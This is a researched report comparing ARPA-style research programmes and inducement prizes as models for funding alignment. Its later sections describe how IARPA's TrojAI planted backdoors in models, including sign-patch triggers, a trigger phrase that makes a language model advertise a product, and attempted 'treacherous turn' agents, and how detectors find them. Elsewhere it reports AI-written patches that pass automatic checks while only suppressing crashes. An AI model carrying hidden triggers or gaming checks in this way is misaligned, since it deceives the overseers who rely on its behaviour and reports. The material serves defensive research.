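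From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E start-ups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar firms (margin of error 1.5 to 3.2 times). Neither rejected applicants nor start-ups funded by the other office had this advantage, so it can't be explained only by inventive firms applying or by public funding leading to more patents.

The ARPA-E firms were no more likely than similar firms to survive, be bought or go public, and they did not raise measurably more venture capital. But there were only 25 ARPA-E firms, so the estimate for venture capital is compatible with anything from 30% less than similar firms to five times as much. The ARPA-E firms did much better than the rejected applicants, who raised venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of other clean-technology firms.

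That last comparison is weaker evidence for ARPA-E than it looks, because the two groups differed from the start. Before 2010, 56% of the winners had venture capital, against 18% of the rejected firms. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for whatever else a director saw in an application. Their rejected firms also came from a list of applicants who had agreed to let ARPA-E publicise their ideas. The list covered only 18% of rejected applications, and firms still looking for money may have been keener to join it.

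So the directors may have helped the firms, or they may have picked firms that would have done well anyway. Being good at picking is valuable too, but if that explains the results, a funder who copied ARPA-E's management and had worse judgement would not get the same results. Researchers could have separated the two explanations if ARPA-E had chosen at random among proposals it considered about equally good.

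Patent counts are another imperfect proxy for ARPA-E's success. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the agency's directors could have raised the count merely by encouraging firms to file, since ARPA-E celebrates patents and its directors can change or end a project.

ARPA-E objected that the study missed start-ups from university research the agency had funded. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) reports that the agency's managers and Anna Goldstein, the study's lead author, nevertheless agreed that ARPA-E was doing what it was meant to do. They thought getting inventions to market would take other programmes and incentives.

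The National Academies gave ARPA-E a cautious review in 2017. After the agency's first six years, about half of its projects had published in scientific journals, 13% had obtained patents and a quarter had attracted further funding. The reviewers found no sign that the agency was failing and warned that pressure for quick successes could damage it. They also said that nobody could yet calculate whether its benefits exceeded its costs, and recommended tracking funded teams for at least ten years after their money ended. Energy technologies usually take decades to reach the market, and ARPA-E's projects last about three years.

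Politicians may not wait that long. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget document *Advanced Research Projects Agency* lists ARPA-E's funding as $460 million in 2025 and $350 million in 2026, and requests about $200 million for 2027.

### Teaching sceptics to count errors

DARPA's work on speech recognition is better evidence for the model, partly because it began with a failure. In 1969 John Pierce, a respected engineer at Bell Labs, complained in a published letter, *Whither Speech Recognition?*, that the field had more in common with "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" than with science. Researchers built impressive machines, but nobody could tell whether one machine improved on another.

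DARPA responded to this kind of criticism in the 1970s with a five-year programme and a numerical target. A system had to understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976. It did so partly because its designers allowed only a narrow range of sentences, which let the program rule out most words at each point. Meeting the target did not convince the sceptics, and DARPA decided not to pay for a follow-up.

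Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s and changed how systems were tested. In what researchers now call the common task method, every team builds its system using the same recordings, then takes the same test on new ones. A neutral body scores the results. For speech, this was the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST.

The usual score was the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substitutes, deletes and inserts, and N is the number of words the speaker said. If the speaker says "show the ships in port" and the system writes "show ships in the port", it has deleted one word and inserted one, so its error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

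David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards described the procedure for the tests in June 1988. Some systems had trained on one person's voice and others had to understand anybody, but all were tested on the same recordings, and a standard program compared their output with the correct words. Unlike earlier rounds, this one included no live tests. Recordings give every system exactly the same input, which is hard to arrange with live speech.

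*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits Wayne's emphasis on evaluation with ending the drought. It says that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time, and that this one succeeded so well that shared tasks and public rankings are now common in machine learning. Church lived through this period and is relying partly on memory. Computers were also getting faster, and IBM had already made progress with statistical methods, so the tests were not the only cause. But they helped, because a researcher could try an idea, count the errors and know by the evening whether it worked, and Wayne could show his superiors a graph of falling error rates.

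### Scoring forecasts

Intelligence agencies had a problem much like Pierce's. Their analysts made forecasts in words such as "likely" or "a serious possibility", which made it hard to tell afterwards whether they had been right. In 2011 IARPA, the agencies' research arm, began a four-year tournament in which five teams of researchers put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a certain country would leave the euro by a certain date.

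IARPA used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier had invented for weather forecasts. For a question with several possible outcomes, the score is

B = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gives to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.5. Researchers average the scores over many days and questions.

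Unlike most proxies, this measure rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. Her expected score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. If she believes 70% and says so, she can expect to score 0.42. If she pretends to be certain, she can expect 0.60. Someone who only cares about finishing first among thousands of people may still do better by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky, but luck counts for less over hundreds of questions.

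IARPA wanted each team to beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. According to *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, Tetlock's team beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other four teams. Tetlock and his colleagues also randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions, and showed that a short training course and working in groups each made people more accurate. This is stronger causal evidence than anything in the studies of ARPA-E.

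IARPA's tournament could only use questions that would have a clear answer fairly soon, but policymakers often want to know about things that are further off or harder to define. Although the test was excellent and the results were striking, intelligence agencies have been slow to change how their analysts work and were not especially eager to have their forecasts scored.

### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

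DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme began in 2012 under the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher. It aimed to protect vehicles from hackers through formal verification, which means writing down exactly what software must do and having a computer check a mathematical proof that it does so. One component was seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. Its designers had proved that it was free of several common kinds of error and that it kept other programs from interfering with one another.

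According to DARPA (2025), when Fisher's programme started, a red team, meaning experts hired to attack a system, could take over its vehicles remotely. DARPA repeated the experiment at the end, by which time the programme had moved from a small quadcopter to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. The attackers had the designs and the source code. According to a press account quoted by the blogger Patrick Durusau, after six weeks the red team had failed to disrupt the helicopter's operation in any way, despite having more access to its network than a real enemy could expect.

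The HACMS engineers deliberately secured only the most important parts of these aircraft and isolated them from the rest. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), an engineer named Cofer explains that hackers might still interrupt a camera over unprotected Wi-Fi but could not get from there to the flight controls. However, the camera on Little Bird could also guide the aircraft, and proving that software handles its inputs correctly does not establish that those inputs are true.

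DARPA reports that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the programme's tools. In 2023, looking back ten years, the agency chose HACMS as its most impactful programme, according to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. DARPA was judging its own work, but the red team's result is hard to dismiss because the same kind of attack had succeeded before.

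HACMS matters to alignment because it shows that proofs can protect a real machine from experts trying to break it. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme later started from a similar hope. But Fisher's teams had to prove properties that engineers can state exactly, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory. Nobody has managed to define with the same precision what it means for a model never to deceive its user.

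### Strategic Computing and an agency without a budget

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, went much worse. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe the program in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA hoped to produce machine intelligence by advancing chips, computer designs, vision, speech and reasoning together. It also planned to build a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

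On paper, the initiative had everything people admire in the ARPA model. Its managers had money and freedom, customers were waiting for the results, and the plan set dated milestones. But the milestones depended on one another. The vehicle needed better vision, which needed faster computers, and the plan assumed that discoveries in each field would arrive in time for the next. The initiative helped develop parallel computing and produced some useful planning software, but it did not come close to machine intelligence.

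The driverless vehicle met some of its early targets. In 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road in Colorado at roughly walking pace, and later it went faster. Shadows and changes in the light could confuse it. A contractor preparing a public demonstration on a familiar road also has good reason to make the software work on that road in particular. DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s, and driverless vehicles did not cross a desert for the agency until the Grand Challenge prize races of the 2000s.

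Wayne's speech research is a useful comparison because DARPA funded much of that decade's speech work through Strategic Computing, which also funded the vehicle. The speech teams were tested on recordings they had never heard, while the vehicle's builders knew the road. Driving is also a harder problem than speech recognition, and computers of the time were very slow for vision. Better tests would not have given the Army its vehicle by 1990, but they might have shown sooner how far away it was.

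HSARPA, the homeland security department's version of DARPA, failed for a different reason. The law that created it in 2002 authorised a $500 million fund. William Bonvillian, who has written widely on the DARPA model, describes how the department's science directorate kept control of the money, so HSARPA never had the independence its name implied. The department reorganised it within a few years and left it with a much smaller role.

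### A test, a customer, freedom or luck?

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that the model suits research with a practical mission, in a young technology, where existing universities, companies and funders are leaving good ideas unused. A technology is young, in their sense, when it is near the bottom of an S-curve. Performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology matures, and a public programme can do most good before the rapid improvement begins. Companies can usually pay to improve a mature technology themselves, and without a mission, a manager has no basis for preferring one project to another. Goldstein told the University of Cambridge that there was no evidence that the model would work well for funding general science.

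These conditions help to explain where the model has been useful, but Strategic Computing met most of them and still disappointed. HSARPA's history suggests that a manager needs control of the money, though Strategic Computing's experience suggests this isn't enough. The Army wanted Strategic Computing's vehicle, so having a customer doesn't guarantee success either. Customers seem to matter more once the research is done and the results need to be adopted. ARPA-E's start-ups had patents but struggled to find buyers, and IARPA's forecasters were accurate but had trouble getting established in the agencies that had paid for them.

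The quality of the test distinguishes the cases better than any other factor. In speech recognition, forecasting and HACMS, people outside the teams judged the results, and one well-prepared demonstration was not enough to pass. Harpy's designers, however, could meet their target by narrowing the task. This pattern comes from only a handful of famous cases, and it is unclear whether good tests caused the progress, because problems that are easy to test may also be easier to solve.

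Luck is also hard to rule out. If an agency runs 50 programmes that each have a 5% chance of a historic success, it has a 92% chance of at least one, and people will then study that programme's manager for lessons. Even Adam Russell, who had 11 years of experience at other ARPAs and helped to start ARPA-H, the American health agency, writes in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology) that he had not appreciated how little anyone knew about what makes an ARPA work. He adds that there are too few examples to learn from.

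Alignment fits the conditions of Azoulay and his colleagues fairly well. It has a mission, its methods are young, and companies have weak incentives to pay for safety that benefits everybody. Speech recognition is an encouraging precedent too, since serious people once doubted that anybody could measure progress in it. But Wayne could compare the machine's output with a person's transcript of each recording, whereas alignment researchers usually have no correct answer against which to check a model's reassuring account of its own motives. IARPA's TrojAI programme avoided this difficulty for one narrow problem by hiding backdoors in models and asking teams to find them.

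## What have inducement prizes achieved, and where have they failed?

Prizes should be easier to judge than ARPA-style programmes, because the goal is fixed and someone either reached it or did not. It is much harder to tell whether they reached it because of the prize.

In 2022 AI Impacts spent 10 to 12 hours collecting prizes offered for specific technical or intellectual goals. The resulting list is useful for finding precedents, but not for estimating how often prizes succeed. Five prizes have their own rows in its condensed table, including Orteig's for the flight between New York and Paris, and each had a winner. No row records a prize that expired unwon, although the Google Lunar X Prize had done so in 2018. AI Impacts warns that the list is incomplete, and any such list will tend to miss failures because people remember the prizes that somebody won.

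Prize money may also have no effect on whether someone solves the problem. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems. In the table, one of these prizes counts as awarded, to Grigori Perelman, who had started on his problem before the offer and turned the money down.

Even Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, acknowledges that systematic evidence of their effects is still emerging. Sponsors tailor each prize to its problem, which makes prizes hard to compare. *Inventing Prizes*, by the economic historian Zorina Khan, argues that several of the most popular stories about prizes are inaccurate. For example, economists like to cite the French government's purchase of Louis Daguerre's photography patent in 1839, but Daguerre never had a French patent and got his money by lobbying.

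### A century of ploughs and reapers

The best systematic evidence comes from farming. Every year the Royal Agricultural Society of England announced which kinds of machinery it wanted improved, and a year later it tested the entries at a national show. Its engineers built an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough, and they tested harvesting machines on a working farm. The judges could also withhold prizes, as they did in 1877 when no sheaf-binding machine worked well enough to win the gold medal. The following year they gave the medal to an improved machine from the American inventor Cyrus McCormick.

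Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards in the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions from 1839 to 1939. Doubling the prize money for a type of machinery raised entries by about 7%, and adding a medal raised them by about 12%. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size, which suggests that inventors wanted to be able to say they had won.

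From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule, so it is very unlikely that the prizes just followed fields where inventors were already busy. In those years, a gold medal raised the number of patents in its field by 12–16%, while doubling the prize money raised it by less than 1%. Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents over the whole century.

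Medals were valuable because they helped winners sell machines. The typical cash prize covered only about a third of the price of one machine, so the study compares medals with small cash prizes. It doesn't show that a medal would have worked better than a £10,000 prize.

Some of the extra patents were probably not extra inventions. The 2011 working paper concluded that inventors switching from other fields could not explain the increase, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), is more cautious and accepts that switching explains part of it. Inventors may also have delayed patenting until the year of the relevant show.

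The Society let inventors have both a patent and a prize. The older Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, and *Prestige and Profit*, also by Khan, finds that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took the patent and ignored the prize. A researcher who can either enter a contest or take a job at an AI company faces a similar choice today, so a prize may attract mostly people with worse alternatives.

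### How many entrants, and how many rules?

Economic theory generally advises sponsors to limit the number of contestants, but most sponsors let anyone enter. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, found support for both policies in 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform for competitive programmers. TopCoder gave the same problem to separate groups of different sizes, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding a rival. On average, each additional rival lowered contestants' scores by about five points, on problems typically worth 250 to 1,000.

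However, a sponsor mostly cares about the best entry, and the effect of extra rivals on the top score depended on the problem. When the solution drew on one field of knowledge, each extra rival lowered the top score by about 5.5 points. When it drew on several fields and it was less obvious how to start, each extra rival raised the top score by about two points. That gain is small and may be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of problem is clearer. The likely explanation is that a larger group tries more approaches to an uncertain problem, and one of them may turn out very well.

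Alignment problems are among the most uncertain, which favours open entry. But TopCoder could mark every program automatically, and a sponsor who cannot recognise the best entry gains much less from extra entries.

TopCoder's problems were also small and self-contained. Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, studied a much larger contest, the $10 million Progressive Automotive X Prize for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They found that real prizes differ from theory in how complicated it is to specify the goal, what motivates contestants, and how much work it takes to run the contest fairly. The sponsor wanted cars that people would buy, so it also had to write rules on safety, emissions and range, and ask for a business plan. Three teams shared the money in 2010, and none of their cars reached mass production. *Innovation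 prizes in practice and theory* uses the same contest to argue that neither economists nor the American policymakers who promoted prizes had properly explained how prizes work.

### Longitude, deserts, films and the Moon

In 1714 the British Parliament promised up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. To earn the full sum, a method had to be practicable, useful and accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. John Harrison, a clockmaker, tried to build a timepiece that would keep the time of a known port throughout the voyage. A sailor could then work out the longitude by comparing that time with local time. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so half a degree allowed an error of two minutes. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, Harrison's watch was wrong by about 39 seconds.

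The prize commissioners did not pay Harrison in full. They argued that one watch that had taken years to make did not prove that other craftsmen could produce more, and Parliament made Harrison reveal his design and show that others could copy it. He received his last payment in 1773, after a bitter dispute. Harrison had good reason to feel cheated, since he had passed the prize's best-known test. The commissioners' concern was also reasonable, because the navy needed a method for all its ships and the voyage had tested only one watch. The original terms could have prevented much of the dispute by stating how many copies a winner must produce.

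It is also unclear how much the £20,000 achieved as a prize. The commissioners had advanced Harrison money for decades, much as a grant-maker would. By 1767 navigators could also use published tables of the Moon's position, so they would have had a workable method without him. However, the hope of a reward had encouraged the work on those tables too.

DARPA's Grand Challenge had a clearer test of success. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled 7.4 miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and in October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, led by Stanford's in just under seven hours. The agency gave out the route only about two hours before the start, so teams, unlike the builders of DARPA's 1980s vehicle, could not tune their software to a familiar road.

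Better sensors and computers would have produced a desert-crossing vehicle eventually, but an improvement from 7 miles to 132 in 19 months is hard to attribute to those alone. The race also brought people into the field. When Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, it hired several of the leading contestants, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. But an empty desert was a poor proxy for a city street or a battlefield. Congress had wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, and the military fell far short.

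The Netflix Prize had an equally clear measure, but its result was less useful. The target was a 10% cut in prediction error, which the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached in 2009 by blending hundreds of models. Netflix never used the full winning system. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of deploying it, and that the company had moved from posting DVDs to streaming, which gave it other evidence of what people liked.

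Netflix did adopt two methods from the team that won a $50,000 intermediate prize in the first year with an improvement of 8.4%. So most of the practical benefit came early and cheaply, and contestants spent nearly two more years on the remaining improvement. The company cancelled a planned second contest after researchers showed they could identify some customers in the supposedly anonymous data.

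In 2007 Google and the X Prize Foundation offered $20 million, out of a $30 million purse, to the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. They extended the deadline several times and let the prize expire in March 2018, before any team had launched. The goal was clear, but contestants had to raise far more than most investors would risk for $20 million and some publicity.

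Not all the work on the Google Lunar X Prize was wasted. SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, reached the Moon in 2019 but crashed. The first company to make a soft landing was Intuitive Machines, in February 2024. It had never entered the contest, and NASA had paid it more than $100 million under a contract. When an attempt costs this much, paying in stages may work better than a prize at the end. Yet rich backers sometimes fund teams even when the prize is unlikely to repay them. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams together spent over $100 million pursuing an earlier $10 million X Prize for private spaceflight, which one of them won in 2004.

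### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and its health counterpart ARPA-H ran a contest to build systems that find and fix software security flaws without human help. Many programs depend on open-source code that a few volunteers maintain, and attackers need only one flaw the volunteers missed.

Before the final began, DARPA had paid out about 70% of the $29.5 million in prizes it announced. Seven small businesses received $1 million each to take part, and seven finalists later received $2 million each to prepare for the final. One finalist was Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The top three teams then shared $8.5 million. Teams had to release their systems as open source to collect their prizes.

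Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the final, which lasted about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that an AI model could not recognise them from its training data. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and nobody could intervene once the systems were running.

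A team earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed with an input that made the program fail, and up to six for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking anything else. Correctly judging somebody else's bug report earned up to one point. Linking the findings about one flaw into a single report could earn up to seven, but a team could lose as many for a wrong link. Most of these scores fell by half between the start of a task and its deadline.

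The organisers also multiplied each team's score on a task by an accuracy factor, which fits the formula 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A team that was right half the time lost 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. The organisers kept the penalty mild to encourage experiments while discouraging spam. Theori still lost 16 points to it, which dropped the team from second place to third and halved its prize to $1.5 million.

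*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, by DARPA's count at the time. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs.

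Later counts of the real flaws were higher, partly because of differences in what counted as a flaw. Zhang and colleagues list 25, of which the teams patched 12. Woeste says in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27, but some had already been fixed or were not what the software's maintainers considered security problems.

DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task, where a task is any scored item, including a verdict on a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched. The cost per flaw is so much higher partly because seven teams were often working on the same one. Neither figure includes the prize money or the two years of engineering.

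The contest rewarded reliability more than its title suggests. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219, largely because its system kept running while its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues later tested existing tools on the contest's 63 software flaws under easy conditions. A standard program that feeds software random inputs found 34 of them, and Claude Code, a general coding assistant, patched 33 when it was given an input that triggered each flaw. They estimate that a system that merely applied such tools reliably would have finished in the top three. Reliability is worth paying for, but a sponsor hoping for new ideas might be disappointed.

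Their most worrying finding is that patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed, 20 (38%) were wrong when people read them. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Another tool did worse, with 26 of 57 wrong (46%). These shares are close to the 47% in the worked example of a $10 million prize, and software security has unusually good tests. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation reports a later review of 630 AI-written patches in which 20–40% were wrong in the same way.

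The released code was hard to use. In March 2026 Chin, Kim and colleagues, in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud set-up that the organisers had since shut down. Chin and colleagues built a framework to run it elsewhere and found ten new bugs, three of them serious. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta has since used the framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and that another finalist, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, 36 of which maintainers have patched. That is real progress in securing software. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million to help teams get their systems adopted.

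Some of this progress would have happened without a prize. Language models improved rapidly between the semifinal and the final, so the contest did not cause all of the improvement in results. AI companies were already selling coding tools, and Claude Code's performance suggests that those tools would have fixed many simple flaws anyway. But the teams solved 16 patching problems that the existing tools could not. The contest probably added most by getting people to combine finding, proving and fixing flaws in one automatic process, and by paying them to give it away.

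### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize offers money for open-source progress on puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The contestant's program gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that at least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle in the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. The final scores came from 120 puzzles that contestants never saw.

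In 2025 the grand prize was $700,000 for a score of 85% within a tight limit on computing power. By the November deadline, 1,455 teams had submitted 15,154 entries. The best entry scored 24% and won $25,000, and the grand prize went unclaimed.

Companies outside the contest were already doing better. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% and that a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. They also cost far more to run, at $2.20 and about $30 a puzzle, compared with 20 cents for the winning entry. Contestants could not use these models because they had to work without internet access. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the companies' models took a different set of 120 puzzles, which had a higher risk of leaking.

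Anthropic and Google would almost certainly have built these models without the $700,000 prize. The contest may still have influenced what companies worked on. By the end of 2025, four leading AI companies were reporting ARC scores when they released new models, so a good score had become an advertisement, as a gold medal once was for a reaper. Such attention can also make a test less reliable. Chollet and colleagues noticed that a Gemini model used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning although it had not been given the code, which suggests that it had been trained on many similar puzzles. They could not tell how much this had raised its score.

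The prize is more likely to have prompted work on small, cheap methods, which companies had less reason to pursue. Judges gave the $50,000 best-paper award, twice the prize for the top score, to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The network scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 45% on the easier first version, and would have won nothing if the contest had paid only for the highest score.

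### Finding out what a prize caused

Sponsors could learn much more from their contests at little extra cost. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers enter simple systems of their own as a baseline. Because AI advances quickly, a sponsor should run that baseline again at the end of the contest with the newest general-purpose models. If the baseline has improved as much as the contestants' systems, the prize has probably added little.

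A sponsor with several problems could go a step further than the Royal Agricultural Society's rotation by drawing lots to decide which problem gets a prize this year, and measuring progress on all of them. The sponsor would need a fair test for each problem, including those without a prize, and an alignment funder may struggle to write even one.

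## What happened when mission agencies took on AI safety problems?

A mission agency that has no fair test for a problem can pay somebody to build one, as DARPA had to do in its Explainable AI programme (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021. XAI funded AI systems that gave reasons for their decisions, along with psychologists who studied whether those reasons helped users. Helping users is a sensible aim but a weak test of safety, because an explanation can satisfy people without being true. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced much the same highlights after the researchers randomised many of the network's weights.

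DARPA's GARD programme, launched in 2019, worked on defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers could test each proposed defence by attacking it and counting its failures, and they built a shared platform called Armory for doing so. But a defence that survives these tests may still fail against an attack that nobody has tried.

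IARPA's TrojAI had an advantage over the other two programmes because its testers planted the faults themselves, so they always knew the right answer. They hid backdoors in about half of a large collection of models, and contractors had to work out which models had them.

### How TrojAI's testers hid a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the agency's summary of the programme, gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An enemy could tamper with its training so that it labels anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests would not reveal this because their pictures would not include the patch.

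This is a useful stand-in for one of the main worries in alignment, that a model will behave well during testing and badly when it has the chance. It is imperfect because a person chose the bad behaviour and the trigger, while a model can become misaligned without anyone choosing either.

IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and work began in 2020. The lead contractors were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. NIST, the standards agency that had scored DARPA's speech systems, ran the tests with help from three other laboratories. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and asked contractors to remove backdoors as well as find them.

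*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the testers planted the backdoors. For the early rounds, they made pictures of traffic signs against street scenes. They added a small coloured polygon to some signs of one class, relabelled those pictures as another class, and trained a model on the mixture. The model learned to read ordinary signs correctly but to misread signs of that one class when the polygon was present.

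The testers also put polygons on other classes of sign and left those labels correct, so that the model would not learn to treat the polygon itself as a sign. Later triggers worked only in one colour or one part of the picture. Some were filters that tinted the whole image, which made them harder to catch with detectors that looked for a small patch.

In text models, the trigger was a word or phrase, and the first ones for large language models were too easy to find. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase after seeing only "mercury", because those words had appeared together so often while the testers were planting the backdoor. The testers then tried a subtler backdoor. When the trigger appeared, the model would answer the user's question properly and then advertise an invented product.

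In one experiment closer to the alignment worry, the testers tried to build game-playing agents that would make a "treacherous turn", behaving well until they had a chance to misbehave. Reese and colleagues report mixed results and list the subject among those that need more work.

### Secret tests and a change of score

The testers made 19,264 models for the official rounds, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. In most rounds they divided the models into three sets. They published the training set with the answers so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the test set secret and used it to score teams on a public leaderboard. They also kept a holdout set to check whether a team had fitted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

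Contractors never received the secret test models. They sent their programs to NIST, which ran them on machines isolated from the internet, and each team could submit about twice a day. IARPA wanted software that would work without an expert's help, and contractors with access to the models could have examined them by hand. This arrangement took a lot more engineering than sending the models out would have, since research code often works only when its author is there to restart it.

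The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln p when a detector assigns probability p to the right answer. A detector that gives 50% every time gets a penalty of 0.69. One that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor gets 2.3, and one that is certain and wrong gets an infinite penalty. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities short of certainty and spent a good deal of time adjusting them to improve the score, which did not help anyone tell a clean model from a backdoored one.

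IARPA therefore switched to AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Capping the probabilities no longer helps, because AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models. An agency under a fixed contract might have been stuck with the first measure, so the switch is a good example of why it is useful to give managers freedom.

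AUC doesn't measure how often an alarm will be right, though, and a buyer needs to know that. Suppose a detector flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. In TrojAI's tests, where half of the models had backdoors, 95% of its alarms would be correct. If one in a thousand models on a public website has a backdoor, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, and a buyer who rejected every flagged model would mostly be rejecting clean ones.

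### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

TrojAI's contractors settled on two main ways of finding backdoors. One is weight analysis, in which they examine the numbers inside a model without running it. This method is based on the idea that planting a backdoor leaves statistical traces in those numbers.

The team from ICSI began with many models known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer, it calculated simple statistics of the weights, such as the largest value, the average and the spread. It also calculated the singular values of the layer's weight matrix, which describe how strongly the layer can stretch its input in different directions. It then trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart using these statistics. For a new model, the program calculates the same statistics, and the classifier estimates the probability that the model is backdoored.

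The neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network does, as long as their connections move with them. Two models could therefore behave identically but look different to a program that compared their weights one by one. Singular values are useful partly because they stay the same when neurons swap places. Other teams sorted the weights first or built classifiers that ignore the order of the neurons.

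This method is usually quick. ICSI's program checked all the models in the first malware-detection round in about ten minutes. But the method needs enough similar models with known answers, and its accuracy tends to fall as models grow. A large network doing a simple task has many more weights than it needs, and a backdoor can consist of tiny changes to many of them.

The testers sometimes made detection easier than they wanted. When they trained models from scratch, each model's weights started from different random values. Training large models this way was too expensive, so they took a published model and trained it a little further. A detector could then compare the weights with those of the published original, and any odd difference stood out.

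### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a suspected backdoor trigger. For an image classifier, the program takes some clean pictures of one class, adds a patch of adjustable pixels to each, and picks another class that the backdoor might lead to. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output, adjusts the pixels, and repeats this until the model assigns the pictures to the chosen class. It also tries to keep the patch small. If a small patch works on nearly every picture, the model probably has a backdoor.

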